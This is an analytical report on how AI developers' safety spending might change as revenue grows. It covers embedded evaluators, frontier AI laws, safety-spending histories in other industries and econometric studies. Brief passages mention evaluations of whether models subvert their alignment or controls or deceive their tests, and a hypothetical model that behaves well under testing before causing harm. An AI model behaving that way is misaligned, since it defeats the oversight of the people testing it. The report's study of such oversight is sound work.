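Developers had let outsiders examine unreleased models before the summer's incidents. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave the non-profit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI, and decided which parts of that information it could publish.

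In the autumn, evaluators began working inside the companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Altman had promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's plan. OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors.

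The pilots at OpenAI are small. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months inside the company investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the access did not meet Altman's commitment.

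Apollo's pilot amounts to two person-years of work, or about $2.4 million at Anthropic's average staff cost. That is about 0.005 per cent of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026, so evaluators barely affect the safety share. By admitting evaluators, a developer mainly risks exposing secrets and receiving an embarrassing report. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to tell what it was not allowed to see.

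### What the law requires

Legal duties could raise safety spending even at a developer that would rather not pay for it. Three sets of rules apply specifically to frontier models, and only the European set deals directly with resources.

| Rules | Duty to fund safety | Must publish the amount? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Resources appropriate to the severe risks | No | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
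| California's SB 53 | None stated | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | None stated | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Companies that sign it agree that senior management will oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing those risks. These resources include staff, money, computing power and access to information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

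The Code requires resources to be appropriate to the risks but sets no minimum. If a developer's revenue tripled, it could comply with a falling safety share if its models became no more dangerous, but could have to raise that share if they became much more dangerous. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries where necessary, but they need not make a safety budget public. The European Commission can request further information, so officials could learn a developer's safety share before the public does.

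California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Developers count as large once their annual revenue passes $500 million, and growth beyond that adds no further duties. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to apply from January 2027, imposes similar duties with faster incident reporting. Compliance takes staff time, but neither law specifies how much a company must spend on safety. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the Californian and European rules in a single document.

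SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, which turns some voluntary promises into legal obligations. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and that OpenAI denied it. The law also gives developers a reason to promise less. A company may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification, and it cannot violate a commitment it has removed.

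California's largest fine for a single violation is fixed at $1 million, so it shrinks relative to revenue as a developer grows. OpenAI took in that much about every 13 minutes at its August 2026 run rate. The European maximum rises with sales and, at 3 per cent, would be $1.2 billion at the same run rate.

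## How safety spending changed as other industries matured

In older industries, safety's share of spending has tended to jump after a law or a scandal, then level off or fall back while sales kept growing. The best evidence comes from American cars and pollution control in American factories, because government agencies measured those costs for decades. Social media is a closer match for AI because it is also fast-growing software, but its figures come from the companies themselves. The figures for nuclear power, medicines and oil refining combine safety with many other costs.

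| Industry | What the figures count | Divided by | Years | Change | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US passenger cars | Equipment linked to safety standards | Price of the car | 1970–2019 | 2.4% to 9.2% | Standards, and some demand from buyers |
| US economy | All pollution control | National output | 1972–1994 | 1.6% to 1.8% | Environmental laws |
| US factories | Pollution-control equipment | Capital investment | 1994–2005 | 7.4% to under 5% | Unclear, partly a new survey |
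| US nuclear plants | Running costs other than fuel | No consistent total | 1970s–1980s | Costs rose, share unknown | Regulation and repairs |
| Medicines | All research and development | Revenue | 2000–2019 | Nearly doubled, to about 25% | Several, including trial requirements |
| BP's Texas City refinery | Budget targets | No consistent total | 1999–2005 | Two cuts of 25% | Company-wide savings |
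| Meta | Safety and security workers | Revenue | 2016–2024 | 362 to 243 per $1 billion, with a peak of 537 | Political scandal, then growth |

### Cars

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began studying the cost of its Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) in 1975. Its contractors take vehicles apart, price the material and labour in each safety component, and multiply the result by 1.51 to cover manufacturers' fixed costs and dealers' margins. Simons (2024), in *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS*, combined these studies into a series for every model year from 1968 to 2019. Dividing his costs by the average price buyers paid, both in 2019 dollars, gives safety's share of a passenger car's price.

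| Year | Safety cost per car | Average price | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $449 | $18,360 | 2.4% |
| 1980 | $570 | $20,130 | 2.8% |
| 1990 | $912 | $26,547 | 3.4% |
| 2000 | $1,632 | $30,284 | 5.4% |
| 2010 | $2,270 | $29,104 | 7.8% |
| 2019 | $2,428 | $26,385 | 9.2% |

The US passenger car industry is the clearest case of a safety share that rose as revenue grew. Americans bought about as many cars in 2000 as in 1970, while the safety cost of each car rose 3.6-fold and its price about 1.6-fold. This gives a revenue elasticity of roughly 2.5, meaning that safety spending rose roughly 2.5% for each 1% rise in revenue.

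The upward trend after 2000 is weaker than it looks. Adjusted for inflation, car prices fell, and if they had stayed at their 2000 level, the safety share in 2019 would have been 8 per cent. Buyers were also switching to pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles, which cost more but carry similar safety equipment. When these light trucks are combined with cars using Simons's sales figures, the safety share for the whole market rose from 4.7 per cent in 2002 to 6.7 per cent in 2010, then levelled off and was 6.6 per cent in 2019.

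Simons also separates equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily from equipment he attributes to the standards. If some percentage of vehicles already had an item before NHTSA proposed a rule, he counts that percentage as voluntary from then on and attributes any further increase to the rule. On this basis, voluntary equipment rose from 1.5 to 3.1 per cent of a car's price between 1970 and 2019, while equipment attributed to the standards rose from 0.9 to 6.1 per cent. The voluntary share doubled, as one would expect if people spend more of their income on survival as they grow richer, but the standards account for about three quarters of the total increase.

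The split between required and voluntary equipment could be wrong in either direction. Manufacturers began fitting antilock brakes, the most expensive item at $402 per vehicle, in the 1980s without being required to, and they might eventually have fitted them to every car. They might also have introduced some equipment early because they expected a rule.

Spending on car safety and the protection it provided did not always move together. Simons assumes that the cost of a typical safety component falls by about 7 per cent each time its cumulative production doubles. The cost of head protection in the upper interior fell from $20.04 per equipped vehicle in 1999 to $12.35 in 2019. Between 1976 and 1985, when no major new standards took effect, the safety cost of an average car fell by 9 per cent because cars became smaller and manufacturers learned to make the parts more cheaply. Spending figures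 alone could have been mistaken for evidence that the industry was losing interest in safety.

The series leaves out basic equipment that every vehicle already had in 1965, such as the horn, as well as automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping systems, for which NHTSA had proposed no standard by January 2021. The true share in 2019 was therefore above 9.2 per cent. The series measures the cost of equipment and includes research only through the general mark-up, so its nearest equivalent for an AI developer is the cost of running safeguards.

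### Pollution control

Pollution control is a useful comparison for harms that a company does not bear itself, because a factory that cleans its waste water protects people who are neither its customers nor its owners. It also has the longest record of the related costs. The US Census Bureau surveyed factories about their spending on it every year but one from 1973 to 1994, and again for 1999 and 2005.

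Across the whole U.S. economy, the share spent on pollution control hardly changed between 1972 and 1994. It was 1.6 per cent of total output in 1972 (U.S. Department of Commerce, 1975, *Pollution Abatement and Control Accounted for 1.6 Percent of Total U.S. Output*) and 1.76 per cent of gross domestic product, or $122 billion, in 1994 (Blodgett, 1997, *Environmental Protection*). The economy nearly doubled after inflation, so spending grew slightly faster than output, with an elasticity just above 1. The 1972 figure was an early estimate, though, and the difference of 0.16 percentage points could come from a change of method.

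Adjusted for inflation, factories' cost of operating pollution controls rose from $7 billion in 1973 to more than $18 billion in 1993, while manufacturing output grew much more slowly. Pollution control's share of factories' operating costs must have risen, but from a very low level, because even in 1993 it was less than 1 per cent.

The average hides large differences between industries. In 1994, Blodgett reports, pollution control cost printers 0.13 per cent of the value of their shipments, chemical companies 1.70 per cent, petroleum companies 3.31 per cent and pulp mills 4.08 per cent. For petroleum companies it also took 47 per cent of all capital investment that year. National spending on air pollution was rising at the time, largely because of the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Ross, Gallaher and colleagues (2004), in *PACE Survey*, likewise found that costs in the most polluting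 industries varied a great deal from year to year as new rules took effect. (PACE is the Census Bureau's survey of pollution abatement costs and expenditures.)

A new rule can cause a burst of capital spending followed by a drop, because the equipment lasts for years. Once a refinery has installed scrubbers, it mainly has to run them. The later figures fit this pattern. Pollution control took 7.4 per cent of factories' capital investment in 1994 but less than 5 per cent in 2005, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *U.S. Manufacturers Spending Billions on Pollution Prevention* (2008). Its operating costs were $20.7 billion in both years, unadjusted for inflation, although manufacturers' sales had grown considerably. The World Resources Institute's *Relative Annual Costs and Expenditures for U.S. Manufacturing (2005)* puts total environmental costs in 2005 below 0.5 per cent of shipments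 for the average factory and at roughly 3 per cent in the ten industries with the highest costs.

The Census Bureau's survey of pollution abatement costs shows how easily a new definition can create a trend. Manufacturers reported average annual costs of about $27 billion between 1990 and 1994, but only about $15 billion for 1999, when the questionnaire defined abatement more narrowly and no longer counted depreciation as an operating cost. In *A Change of PACE*, Becker and Shadbegian (2004) adjusted for the differences they could measure and still found a 27 per cent fall between 1994 and 1999. They suspected that much of this came from vaguer instructions and less checking of the answers. The measured fall was 60 per cent in the petroleum industry, while steel and pulp mills reported increases.

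The share depends on the accounting, even for a single year. Ross and colleagues give an average of 0.9 per cent of shipments for 1990 to 1994, while Blodgett gives 0.71 per cent for 1994. Blodgett subtracts costs that factories recovered, and depreciation, to avoid counting equipment both when a factory buys it and as it wears out. Adding both back raises his figure to 0.92 per cent. Streitwieser (1995), in *Evaluation and Use of the Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures Survey*, gives 0.7 per cent for operating costs and 0.3 per cent for capital spending in 1992, which together are close to the higher figure.

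AI developers could borrow some of the survey's rules for reporting safety spending. From 1992, the U.S. Census Bureau told factories to report an expense only if its primary purpose was to protect the environment (*Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures*, 1996). A similar test for safety would exclude most training that makes a model follow instructions. The bureau also distinguished equipment that cleans up waste at the end of a process from changes to the process itself. Filters on a chatbot's answers resemble cleanup equipment, while safer training methods resemble process changes. Ross and colleagues warn that prevention through process changes is much harder to measure, because it is often an inseparable part of a larger project.

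The survey also missed research and development that companies paid for centrally, because it went to individual factories. This gap would matter even more for AI, since a similar survey would count a developer's spending on classifiers and moderators but miss its spending on alignment researchers.

In *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses?*, Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2013) found that operating costs for pollution control, per unit of economic activity, rose with the size of both the factory and the firm, after accounting for industry, state and year. Size itself may not be the cause, since large polluters may face stricter rules and more inspections. But the finding counts against the idea that bigger companies can always protect the public at a lower cost per dollar of sales.

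### Nuclear power, medicines and oil

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 changed how American utilities ran their reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission required changes to control rooms, operator training and emergency plans. By the end of the year, the utilities had set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends experienced staff from other plants to examine each reactor and reports privately to the owner's senior management. The utilities had a shared interest in this because another accident at any plant could have led the government to restrict them all.

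In 1988 the US Energy Information Administration found that the cost of operating reactors, excluding fuel, had grown substantially faster than inflation over the previous decade. Most routine operating cost was labour, and utilities also paid for large modifications, some of which the regulator had ordered. But the figures do not separate safety from ordinary maintenance, and no consistent count of safety staff is known. Construction costs had also been climbing for years before the Three Mile Island accident. The accident is therefore good evidence that an accident can create new safety institutions, but weaker evidence about the size of the safety share.

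The turning point for medicines was a 1962 US law that required companies to prove a new drug worked, as well as that it was safe, before they could sell it. Safety was already a requirement, and Congress added the new one after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen estimated in 2016 that companies spent an average of $1.4 billion on research for each drug they brought to market, including the cost of failures, and that about 70 per cent of this went on trials in people. The Congressional Budget Office found in 2021 that drug companies spent about a quarter of their revenue on research and development, almost twice the share in 2000.

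Drug companies would do much of that spending even if the law did not require it, because they want to know whether their drugs work, and a trial that measures benefits also reveals side effects. Research costs have also risen because companies are trying to treat harder diseases and many candidate drugs fail. Still, the industry shows how testing can keep pace with sales over several decades. A company earns nothing from a new drug until it has paid for the trials, so it cannot raise revenue first and test later. No frontier AI developer needs comparable approval for each new model.

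By contrast, BP cut budgets as it grew, including at its refinery in Texas City. It merged with Amoco, the refinery's owner, at the end of 1998 and bought another oil company in 2000, and the price of oil roughly tripled between 1998 and 2004. In March 2005 an explosion at the refinery killed 15 workers and injured about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that BP had set targets to cut budgets by 25 per cent in 1999 and by another 25 per cent for 2005, although much of the refinery's equipment was in disrepair. These targets applied to general budgets, and nobody knows how much of the cuts fell on safety. After the explosion BP promised to spend $1 billion on improving the site.

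Before the explosion, a low rate of personal injuries reassured BP's managers. That rate mostly reflected falls, cuts and other everyday accidents, which have little to do with whether a tower of petrol will overflow. An AI developer could make a similar mistake if it judged its safety by how rarely its chatbot gives offensive answers.

People often cite commercial aviation as an industry that combined growth with safety, but there is no known long-run data on airlines' safety spending. Economists who study airlines and mines have mostly had to rely on accident and injury data. A falling accident rate does not show that safety's share of spending rose. Better engines can make flying safer and cost less to maintain, just as head protection in cars became cheaper without becoming worse.

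### Social media

Meta, called Facebook until October 2021, has disclosed more about its safety workforce than any frontier developer. Reuters' *Facebook spent over $13 billion on safety, security since 2016* (2021) reported that the company had 40,000 people working on safety and security, up from 10,000 five years earlier. The table adds figures the company gave in other years, along with revenue and employee counts from its annual reports.

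| Year | Safety and security workers | Revenue | Employees at year end | Safety workers per $1 billion of revenue | Safety workers per 100 employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10,000 | $27.6 billion | 17,048 | 362 | 59 |
| 2017 | 10,000 | $40.7 billion | 25,105 | 246 | 40 |
| 2018 | 30,000 | $55.8 billion | 35,587 | 537 | 84 |
| 2019 | 35,000 | $70.7 billion | 44,942 | 495 | 78 |
| 2021 | 40,000 | $117.9 billion | 71,970 | 339 | 56 |
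| 2023 | 40,000 | $134.9 billion | 67,317 | 297 | 59 |
| 2024 | 40,000 | $164.5 billion | 74,067 | 243 | 54 |

The last column is a ratio, not a share of staff. Arise News' *Facebook Spent $13bn on Safety And Security Since 2016* notes that the 40,000 include outside contractors who moderate content, while the employee count does not. Meta has not published a regular breakdown, so the share of its employees who work on safety is unknown.

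Facebook (now Meta) tripled its safety workforce in about a year. It had learned that Russian operatives used its platform to influence the 2016 US election, and Congress was holding hearings. In November 2017 the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that security spending would significantly reduce profits. The elasticity of the safety workforce with respect to revenue was about 3.5 between 2017 and 2018. Over the next six years revenue nearly tripled but the workforce grew by only a third, an elasticity of 0.27. By 2024 Meta had no more safety workers per dollar of revenue than before the expansion.

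Comparing only 2016 with 2021 would not show any of this. Revenue and the number of safety workers both roughly quadrupled between those years, which gives an elasticity of 0.95 and suggests that safety kept pace with the business. Comparing only two dates for an AI developer could mislead in the same way.

The later decline does not necessarily mean weaker protection. Software took over much of the work of finding fake accounts and banned content, which makes spending a better measure than headcount. Facebook's *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021) also describes safety specialists working inside product teams and a review of products for possible abuse before launch. Revenue also grew because each user brought in more advertising money, which does not create more posts to check.

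Meta's published totals suggest that its safety spending fell as a share of revenue. Facebook said in September 2021 that it had invested more than $13 billion in safety and security since 2016, which was about 3.6 per cent of its revenue over the period. *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts* (Wagner, 2021) describes the count as beginning after the November 2016 election, which would make the share 3.9 per cent. Meta's undated page *Preventing Election Interference* gives a total of more than $20 billion, a figure the company was using by late 2023. If both totals are close to the real amounts, Meta spent about 2.5 per cent of its revenue on safety between the two statements.

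A third figure suggests the opposite. In October 2024 Meta's head of public policy for Canada said that the company had invested more than $50 billion in safety since 2016, according to the parliamentary record on openparliament.ca (2024). This would put safety spending since September 2021 at about 9 per cent of revenue, or nearly 6 per cent if she meant Canadian dollars. But to get from $20 billion to $50 billion in about a year, Meta would have had to spend almost a fifth of its revenue on safety. More likely, the statements used different definitions or one of them was wrong. Meta also had a motive to count generously in the first total, which it published a few days after newspapers reported that it had failed to fix harms its own researchers had identified.

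Meta cut its workforce from 86,482 to 67,317 during 2023 but continued to report around 40,000 people working on safety and security. If that figure was accurate throughout, the ratio of safety workers to employees rose from 46 to 59 per 100 even though the number of safety workers did not change. In January 2025 the company announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its content rules. No known later count shows how this affected staffing.

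Twitter, now called X, made deeper cuts. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and reduced its staff from almost 8,000 to about 1,500 within six months. Australia's online safety commissioner forced the company to disclose some of the cuts, and later reported that its global trust and safety workforce, including contractors, had fallen by 30 per cent by May 2023. Total staff fell by about 80 per cent, so the ratio of trust and safety workers to employees more than tripled.

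By that measure Twitter was giving safety a higher priority than ever, even though it had 80 per cent fewer engineers working on trust and safety and the commissioner found that it had become slower to respond to reports of hateful content. Contract moderators made up most of the remaining workforce. A safety share can therefore rise during a collapse because the company is shrinking faster than its safety department, and the people who leave may be the hardest to replace.

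### Growth, shocks and laws

None of the measured shares changed smoothly with revenue. Even in the car industry, which had the steadiest rise, about 64 per cent of the increase in safety costs between 1968 and 2019 came in two periods totalling ten years. In the first, from 1989 to 1995, manufacturers added antilock brakes and frontal air bags to most cars. In the second, from 2006 to 2010, they added tyre-pressure monitors, side air bags and electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skids.

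Revenue still matters because it determines how much a company can spend on safety after a shock, though growth alone may not cause that spending. Facebook could triple its safety workforce in a year partly because its operating profit was about half of its revenue in 2017. A company losing money would have had to borrow, raise capital or cut other spending.

Whether the increase lasts seems to depend on the law. Every new car must have air bags, so manufacturers cannot drop them when public attention fades, and the safety share of the market held steady after 2010. No law fixed the size of Meta's safety workforce, and the ratio fell within a few years as Meta grew. AI developers in 2026 are closer to Meta's situation, since none of the frontier AI laws in force sets a minimum amount of safety spending.

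These cases are not a random sample. People study the Texas City refinery because it exploded, and hardly anyone has examined refineries that made similar cuts without an accident. This makes it look as if cuts usually end in disaster and disasters usually bring reform. The better data are selective too, because governments tend to start measuring safety costs when they start regulating. NHTSA's series begins in 1968, when its first standards took effect, and the pollution survey began in 1973, soon after the main federal environmental laws. Industries whose safety share fell gradually without a scandal may have left no figures.

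### Where AI differs

AI developers have grown much faster than any of these industries. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold in one year, while Facebook's took five years to quadruple. Even in the slower-growing car industry, frontal air bags became standard for drivers and front passengers only in the late 1990s, more than a decade after NHTSA proposed the rule that led to them in October 1983. If AI regulation took that long, developers could go through many generations of models before a requirement applied to every developer.

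Car makers could also measure how well safety features worked. An engineer can crash a car with and without an air bag, and a regulator can count road deaths after air bags are introduced. AI developers can similarly test a filter against known attacks, and filters can become cheaper much faster than car parts, as Anthropic's classifiers did. Alignment research has no comparable test, and a regulator would find it hard to require an alignment technique before anyone has invented one and shown that it works.

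Narrow safety work is meant to prevent severe harms for which there is no record of past accidents. After Three Mile Island, thalidomide and Texas City, investigators had specific failures to fix, and the industries survived to fix them. Developers can also learn from smaller AI incidents, but those of 2026 mostly taught them about network security and monitoring. They would learn little from these about a model that behaved well in every test and caused serious harm only after it had gained wide access to other systems. If the first clear warning of such a failure is itself a catastrophe, developers would have to raise safety spending before the kind of accident that led other industries to raise theirs.

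## Statistical studies of firms' finances and safety

Industry histories cannot show how much revenue affected safety, because laws and technology were changing at the same time as sales. Economists get closer to an answer by comparing firms in the same year, or by following one firm as its finances change. They find that extra cash usually makes firms safer, while a surge in demand can make them more dangerous. But their studies measure accidents, injuries and safety violations, not safety spending.

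### Spare cash and the temptation to hurry

More money can make a firm safer or less safe. The cash effect lets a firm replace worn equipment or train staff when it couldn't afford to before. The demand effect makes each hour of output earn more, so an hour spent on training or maintenance costs more in lost sales, and managers are tempted to hurry.

Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, put both effects into one model. A firm sells output q at price p. Its accidents, A, rise with output and fall with training, T, and safety equipment, E. Each accident costs the firm κ and each unit of equipment costs R, so the firm maximises:

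pq − κA(q, T, E) − RE

Training takes workers away from production, so T falls as q rises. A higher price also strengthens the firm's finances and makes equipment cheaper to finance, so R falls as p rises. A price rise therefore causes some accidents by increasing output and reducing training, but prevents others by increasing equipment purchases. In the model, either effect can be larger. But if the firm receives money while p stays the same, its best level of output does not change, and it buys more equipment and has fewer accidents.

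The stronger effect therefore depends on where the money comes from, and on who is watching the managers.

| Setting | Change in finances or ownership | Change in harm | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small US airlines | Profit margin up one percentage point | 2–3% fewer accidents | Cash |
| Large US airlines | The same | No clear change | – |
| Listed US firms | Large rise in cash flow | 8–12% fewer injuries | Cash |
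| US metal mines | Price of the mine's own metal up 10% | 1.5% more injuries per worker | Demand |
| US metal mines | Prices at the owner's other mines up 10% | 0.2% fewer injuries per worker | Cash |
| Listed US firms | Profits just meet forecasts | About 12% more injuries | Spending cuts and heavier workloads |
| US coal mines | A listed owner replaces a private one | 57% more violations of one kind | Pressure for profit |
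| US workplaces | Listed owner, compared with a private one | About 15% fewer injuries | Outside scrutiny |
| Listed US firms | Private equity buyout | 11–15% fewer injuries | Closer monitoring, probably |

### Metal mines

US metal mines offer the clearest test because world markets set metal prices. The United States produces less than 10 per cent of the world's supply of almost every metal that Charles and colleagues studied, so a single mine's safety record cannot affect the price. The researchers combined quarterly prices for 16 commodities between 1983 and 2015 with each mine's injuries, working hours and inspection results, and compared each mine with itself a year earlier.

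When a metal's price rose by 1 per cent, mines that produced it increased their working hours by 0.33 per cent in the next quarter, and injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15 per cent. Inspectors on routine visits found 0.13 per cent more violations. Severe injuries, which are hard to hide, also increased, which suggests that the rise in injuries was not just a matter of workers reporting more of them in good times, when they are less afraid of losing their jobs. New recruits explain only part of the rise, since injuries also increased among workers who had been at the mine for more than six months.

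To isolate the cash effect, Charles and colleagues looked at companies that own mines producing different metals. If the price of silver rises, a company with a silver mine and a gold mine has more money for both, but the gold mine's output is worth no more than before. A 1 per cent rise in prices at a company's other mines was associated with 0.021 per cent fewer injuries per worker, about a seventh of the size of the effect of a mine's own prices. The cash effect may be stronger than this suggests, because the company may pass only part of the extra money on to its other mines.

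The study's main weakness is that it uses data on prices, not on the cash each mine received or its spending on safety. Most of the price changes were also temporary, and their effects on injuries appeared within months. A lasting boom might give a mine time to install better equipment, so the balance between the two effects could be different over several years.

### Airlines and firms short of cash

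Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She related each airline's accidents to its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year, so that the cost of an accident could not affect the margin it was compared with. She also controlled for the number and length of flights, experience, foreign routes and industry-wide changes over time.

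In Rose's data, a margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference, was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when she compared each airline with its own long-run average, which makes it less likely that it arose only because good managers produced both profits and safety.

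The link was strongest at small airlines, where each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 2 to 3 per cent fewer accidents. At large airlines there was no clear link. The accident data were too limited to establish that the two groups differed, so Rose also examined incidents (hazardous events that fell short of an accident) at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. An extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but slightly more at large ones. This may be because large airlines find it easier to raise money, or because regulators watch them more closely. Reporting habits could also explain part of the difference, because airlines have some discretion over what counts as an incident.

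According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, a later study of data on 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below recent levels. Accidents were more likely when an airline was close to its profit goal. If this is right, more profit does not always mean more safety, since an airline close to its goal has the most to gain from a small saving.

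In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Cohn and Wardlaw tested whether firms' finances affect workplace safety across many industries. They used 43,721 yearly records from workplaces owned by 2,251 listed US firms between 2002 and 2009. When a firm's debt rose by 22 per cent of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6 per cent more injuries the next year. Firms with more cash also had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when they followed the same workplace over time.

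Cohn and Wardlaw studied three events that changed some firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 a temporary tax cut let US firms bring home foreign profits cheaply. In the 2008 financial crisis, firms with large debts falling due had trouble refinancing them. Changes in the oil price changed how much oil companies could spend on their other businesses, such as factories. In all three cases, injuries fell where cash increased and rose where it decreased. They estimate that a large increase in cash flow, equal to about 15 per cent of a firm's assets, would reduce injuries by 8 to 12 per cent.

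The three events give consistent results, but each test has flaws. Injury rates at the firms hit hardest by the financial crisis were already following a different trend from those at the comparison firms. The oil test covers only 150 affected workplaces at 19 firms. The size of the effect also depends on assumptions about how much cash each firm gained or lost.

Newer work mostly supports the cash effect. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that safety worsens when firms break the terms of their loans and creditors press them to cut costs. City University of Hong Kong's *Building a safer future* describes a working paper by Effah, Qi and Zhang that links stricter environmental rules to more workplace safety violations, especially at firms short of money. Firms that must by law pay for one kind of protection can therefore have less to spend on another. An AI developer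 with a tight budget might similarly meet new rules on safeguards by spending less on alignment research.

### Profit forecasts

Investors punish listed companies whose profits fall even a cent a share short of analysts' forecasts. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injuries at firms that just met or narrowly beat those forecasts with injuries at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. The sample was 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 firms, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured at firms that just met or narrowly beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others. After allowing for other differences between firms,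 the gap in injury rates was 5 to 15 per cent.

Among firms that narrowly met earnings expectations, injuries were higher where managers had cut optional spending and where output per worker had risen. This suggests that firms saved on safety and made people work harder. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) explains that the link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at firms with large government contracts. Governments often refuse contracts to firms with poor safety records, so contractors had more to lose from an injury.

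The main weakness is that Caskey and Ozel did not observe the pressure itself. A firm that narrowly meets its forecast may have done so through effort or by chance. Other studies suggest that analysts can also benefit safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds fewer injuries at firms that more analysts follow, and more discussion of safety when those firms present their results. Li and Zhang, in *Does share pledging affect workplace safety?*, found more injuries at firms whose executives had pledged their own shares, but the link was weaker where more analysts followed the firm.

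### Going public and going private

Studies have found conflicting effects of a stock market listing on safety. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) used data on 4,257 US coal mines to compare the same mine before and after a listed company bought it or its owner went public. Violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57 per cent, and deaths increased sharply. Coal output per hour of mining rose by 13 per cent.

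Violations likely to cause an accident did not increase in the same way. The listed owners seem to have cut corners where any single lapse would probably go unpunished, which is also the danger with narrow safety work. The whole effect came from years when coal prices were falling and managers had to defend their profits. Like the metal mines, these mines had a reason to hurry, but it was weak profits rather than strong demand. However, only 68 of the 1,411 owners were ever listed. Companies also choose which mines to buy, so part of the change could reflect other plans they had for those mines.

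Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, found the opposite across many industries. Listed firms had 7.9 injuries a year per 100 employees and private firms had 8.4. When the researchers followed the same workplaces over time and controlled for size, debt and other differences, listing was associated with about 15 per cent fewer injuries. They attribute this to scrutiny. Regulators inspected listed firms more often and fined them more, and when local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed firms than at private ones.

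The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The online appendix to *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* corrects for the kinds of firms that choose to list, which makes the estimate about four times as large. That would imply that listing prevents around 60 per cent of injuries, which is hard to believe. The benefit may also be smaller for AI developers. Liang told Georgetown McDonough's *Office Hours* that reporters and regulators, with limited attention, focus on visible firms. Frontier developers were highly visible long before any of them listed.

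Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied listed companies that investment firms bought and took private. They matched 244 of these companies to more than 13,000 workplaces. Injuries per employee fell by 11 to 15 per cent between the four years before a buyout and the four years after it, even though buyouts usually add a lot of debt. Executives said the new owners monitored operations more closely. The fall was larger at companies that had shown signs of pressure for short-term profits before the buyout. But the buyers reorganised these companies in many ways at once, so it is hard to know which change made them safer.

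Neither public nor private ownership is safer everywhere. Private coal companies whose owners lived near the mine and private equity firms that tracked injury figures had reasons to care about safety, while many other private firms had little outside scrutiny. After an AI developer goes public, the powers and motives of its new owners and directors probably matter more than the listing itself.

### How far the results carry to AI developers

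Injuries can rise even when a firm spends more on safety. In Charles and colleagues' model, a mine buys more safety equipment when its metal becomes more valuable, but it can still have more accidents because it digs faster. None of these studies can therefore give a revenue elasticity of safety spending. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that firms generally do not track their safety spending. One exception they found was Patterson-UTI, an oil and gas drilling company, which estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010.

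AI safety also differs from workplace and airline safety in who is at risk. A firm pays for injuries to its workers through compensation, lost working time and the higher wages that dangerous jobs require. Cohn and Wardlaw roughly estimate this cost at $99,000 per injury. An airline can lose passengers to competitors after a crash. But an AI disaster could mostly harm outsiders, whose losses the developer does not bear, so spare cash might increase narrow safety work less than it improves safety for factory workers.

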